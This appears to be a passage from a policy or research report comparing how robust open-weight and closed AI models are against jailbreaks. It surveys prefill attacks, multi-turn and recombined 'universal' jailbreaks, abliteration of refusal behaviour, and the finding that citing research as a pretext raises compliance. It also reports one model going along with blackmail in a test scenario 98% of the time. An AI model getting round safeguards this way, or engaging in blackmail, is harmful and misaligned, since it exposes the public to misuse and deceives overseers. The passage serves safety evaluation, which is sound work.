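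With those cautions, K3's refusal rates can be compared with the filing's pass marks, which require a model to refuse at least 95% of forbidden questions and at most 5% of harmless ones. Moonshot's service would pass on the forbidden questions but fail badly on the harmless ones, and the weights would do the reverse. The filing uses other questions, so this comparison doesn't show how K3 did in its real assessment, but a developer could get different verdicts on the same model depending on whether the assessor tested the service or the weights.

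However, the filter doesn't adequately explain the outside test results. FAR.AI's attacks on V4 Pro succeeded through DeepSeek's own API, and K3 attempted exploits in tests by UK AISI and CAISI while it was still available only as a hosted model. On paper, the filing's main test also uses raw output rather than output from a filtered service.

### Open-weight models from other countries, and closed ones

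If open weights themselves cause the failures, American and European open-weight models should fail about as often as Chinese ones, and closed models should fail much less often. How closely the test results match this prediction depends on the attack.

The open-weights explanation fits prefill attacks well, because anyone with a private copy of a model can carry them out. The attacks worked on nearly every model in FAR.AI's study, including Llama and gpt-oss. Many models were vulnerable without the prefill. When Struppek and colleagues repeated the requests without one, success rates were already high for most Llama 3 and Llama 4 models, so R1-0528's weakness in that test was not specifically Chinese.

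Open weights can't explain why ordinary jailbreaks work better on some of these models than on others. Cisco's multi-turn attacks succeeded between about 26% and 93% of the time, depending on the model, though all the models tested had public weights.

Open-weight models also differ from one another in how safely they respond to direct requests. Tech Against Terrorism, which works on terrorists' use of technology, piloted a counter-terrorism benchmark in July 2026. It graded nearly 2,500 answers from 27 models, 23 of them open-weight. Each request was a single message with no jailbreak. Anthropic's Claude and Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi, ranked safest, with the Chinese developer MiniMax close behind. The pilot covered only 26 of the 152 kinds of misuse on the organisation's list, so the order could change in a fuller test.

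Closed models fail too, most clearly in FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard*. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) broke published jailbreaks down into 67 building blocks and recombined them. They ran 1,000 random combinations and 500 chosen by experts against four closed models in the week of 13 July. They called a jailbreak universal if it worked on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one of five fields: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and hacking.

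| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 chosen by experts | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

On Grok 4.5, about one in 16 random combinations was universal, and experts succeeded with more than three in four. xAI and Google had not published the weights of these models and could have put filters around the models. These failures therefore can't be due to open weights or the Chinese filing.

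The zeros for Claude and GPT are useful but limited evidence. If none of 1,000 random attacks works, the true share that would work is probably below about 0.3%, but only for attacks of the same kind. Timm and colleagues left out methods that adapt to a model's replies, and those methods are often more powerful. The cost figures also assume FAR.AI's own tools, and *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* warns that these figures measure how hard an attack is to find, not what anyone would pay for it.

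The leaderboard has no open-weight models, so it can't show where V4 Pro or K3 would rank. Cisco tested open-weight and closed models in separate studies. SiliconANGLE reports that single-turn attacks on the 15 closed models succeeded between 2.2% and 64.9% of the time, depending on the model. In Cisco's earlier study of eight open-weight models, the highest single-turn success rate was about 22%. Unless the prompts changed a lot between the studies, at least one closed model was easier to jailbreak with a single message than any of those open-weight models.

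### Different effort under the same rules

If the results depend on each developer's effort, Chinese models should differ widely from one another, even though their developers face the same filing requirement, and American models should also differ widely. Each model should also do well on the subjects its developer worked on and poorly on others.

Results vary widely among Chinese models and among American ones. GLM-5.2 did better than V4 Pro and K2.6 on CAISI's biology questions, and another Z.ai model was far harder to jailbreak than Qwen3-32B in Cisco's test conversations. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking refused most of the repeated requests that R1-0528 answered. In Anzen's blackmail scenario, V4 Pro went along with the blackmail 98% of the time, far more than K3 in either set-up. FAR.AI's estimated costs for the American models differ more than a hundredfold.

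Differences within one model are even better evidence, because they hold the developer, the weights and the hosting constant. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on his team's work at UK AISI, Davies (2025) describes a model that took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but about ten minutes for other harmful requests. He attributes the difference to companies' investment in guarding against a narrow set of dangers. Similarly, FAR.AI's experts found ten universal jailbreaks for biology in Grok 4.3 and none in Grok 4.5, but the newer model did no better in the other four fields.

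Davies found only a weak link between models' scores on a standard science benchmark and their robustness in a public attack contest, which is evidence against the rival theory that models become harder to jailbreak simply by getting smarter. FAR.AI's summary of his talk gives an R² of 0.097, so the benchmark accounted for about a tenth of the variation in robustness. His team needed ten minutes to jailbreak one model and more than seven hours to jailbreak another released six months later.

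Outsiders mostly judge a developer's safety effort by its models' test results, so using that effort to explain the results risks circular reasoning. There is little direct evidence of effort. DeepSeek used safety rewards only briefly in R1's final stage of training, and R1 did badly. Z.ai delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights to strengthen the model's controls, but the released version still refused none of Irregular's attack scenarios, apparently because the work addressed the wrong weakness.

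The filing may still matter because it gives every developer a reason to work on political content but no reason to work on jailbreaks. Resistance to jailbreaks therefore depends on how much each company chooses to spend on it. That spending also achieves less for open-weight models. Davies reports much less progress where attackers can change the weights directly, and FAR.AI's summary describes open-weight models as 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones.

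### Abliteration and the lower bound

When a model is about to refuse, its internal activity tends to change in a recognisable way. Abliteration edits the weights to prevent this change while leaving most of the model's knowledge intact. The edit may also make the model write worse answers or behave differently on unrelated tasks.

Tech Against Terrorism's pilot included two altered versions of open-weight models that other people had made and put online. They complied with 89% and 100% of requests. Across the whole pilot, models refused 57% of requests outright, and for another 15% they began by refusing but then supplied the content. If the answers were spread evenly, each model gave about 90, enough to rule out chance as the reason for such high rates. But two altered models can't show how well such alterations work on a model as large as K3, and a model can comply with a request without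 answering it correctly. Tech Against Terrorism knew of no major open-weight release whose developer had published a test of removing the model's safeguards.

CAISI treats the results of prompt-based tests as a lower bound on misuse, because someone with a private copy of the model can also edit its weights. This holds if the testers counted only real successes, but a lenient grader can push the measured rate above what an attacker would actually achieve.

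The usual reply is that refusals still deter people without the skill or patience to get round them. K3.1 Pro complied with only 0.3% of FAR.AI's direct requests, so someone who asks plainly and then gives up will almost always get nothing. It is less certain how many people would give up, because even those without much skill can download a model someone else has altered, if they can run it, or copy a jailbreak from social media. In Tech Against Terrorism's pilot, merely giving research as the reason for a request, instead of an explicit wish to do harm, raised compliance from 17% to 42%.

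Hosted services can also deter people who keep trying by revoking their access, which nobody can do to someone running a private copy. OpenAI revoked Agarwal's access for prohibited biological use after he had sent it questions from a biology test, some of them for grading. He was a legitimate tester, so the revocation was in a sense a mistake, and it came only after the answers had gone out.

The two positions can be combined in a simple calculation. Suppose a share *s* of would-be wrongdoers only ever make direct requests, which the model answers at a rate *d*, and everyone else uses an attack that works at a rate *r*. The overall rate is then

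*sd* + (1 − *s*)*r*

In FAR.AI's figures for K3.1 Pro, *d* is 0.3% and *r* is up to 99.4%. If nine in ten people stop at direct requests, about 10% of requests succeed. If half do, about 50% succeed. The success rate therefore depends mostly on *s*, which none of the tests in the table measures.
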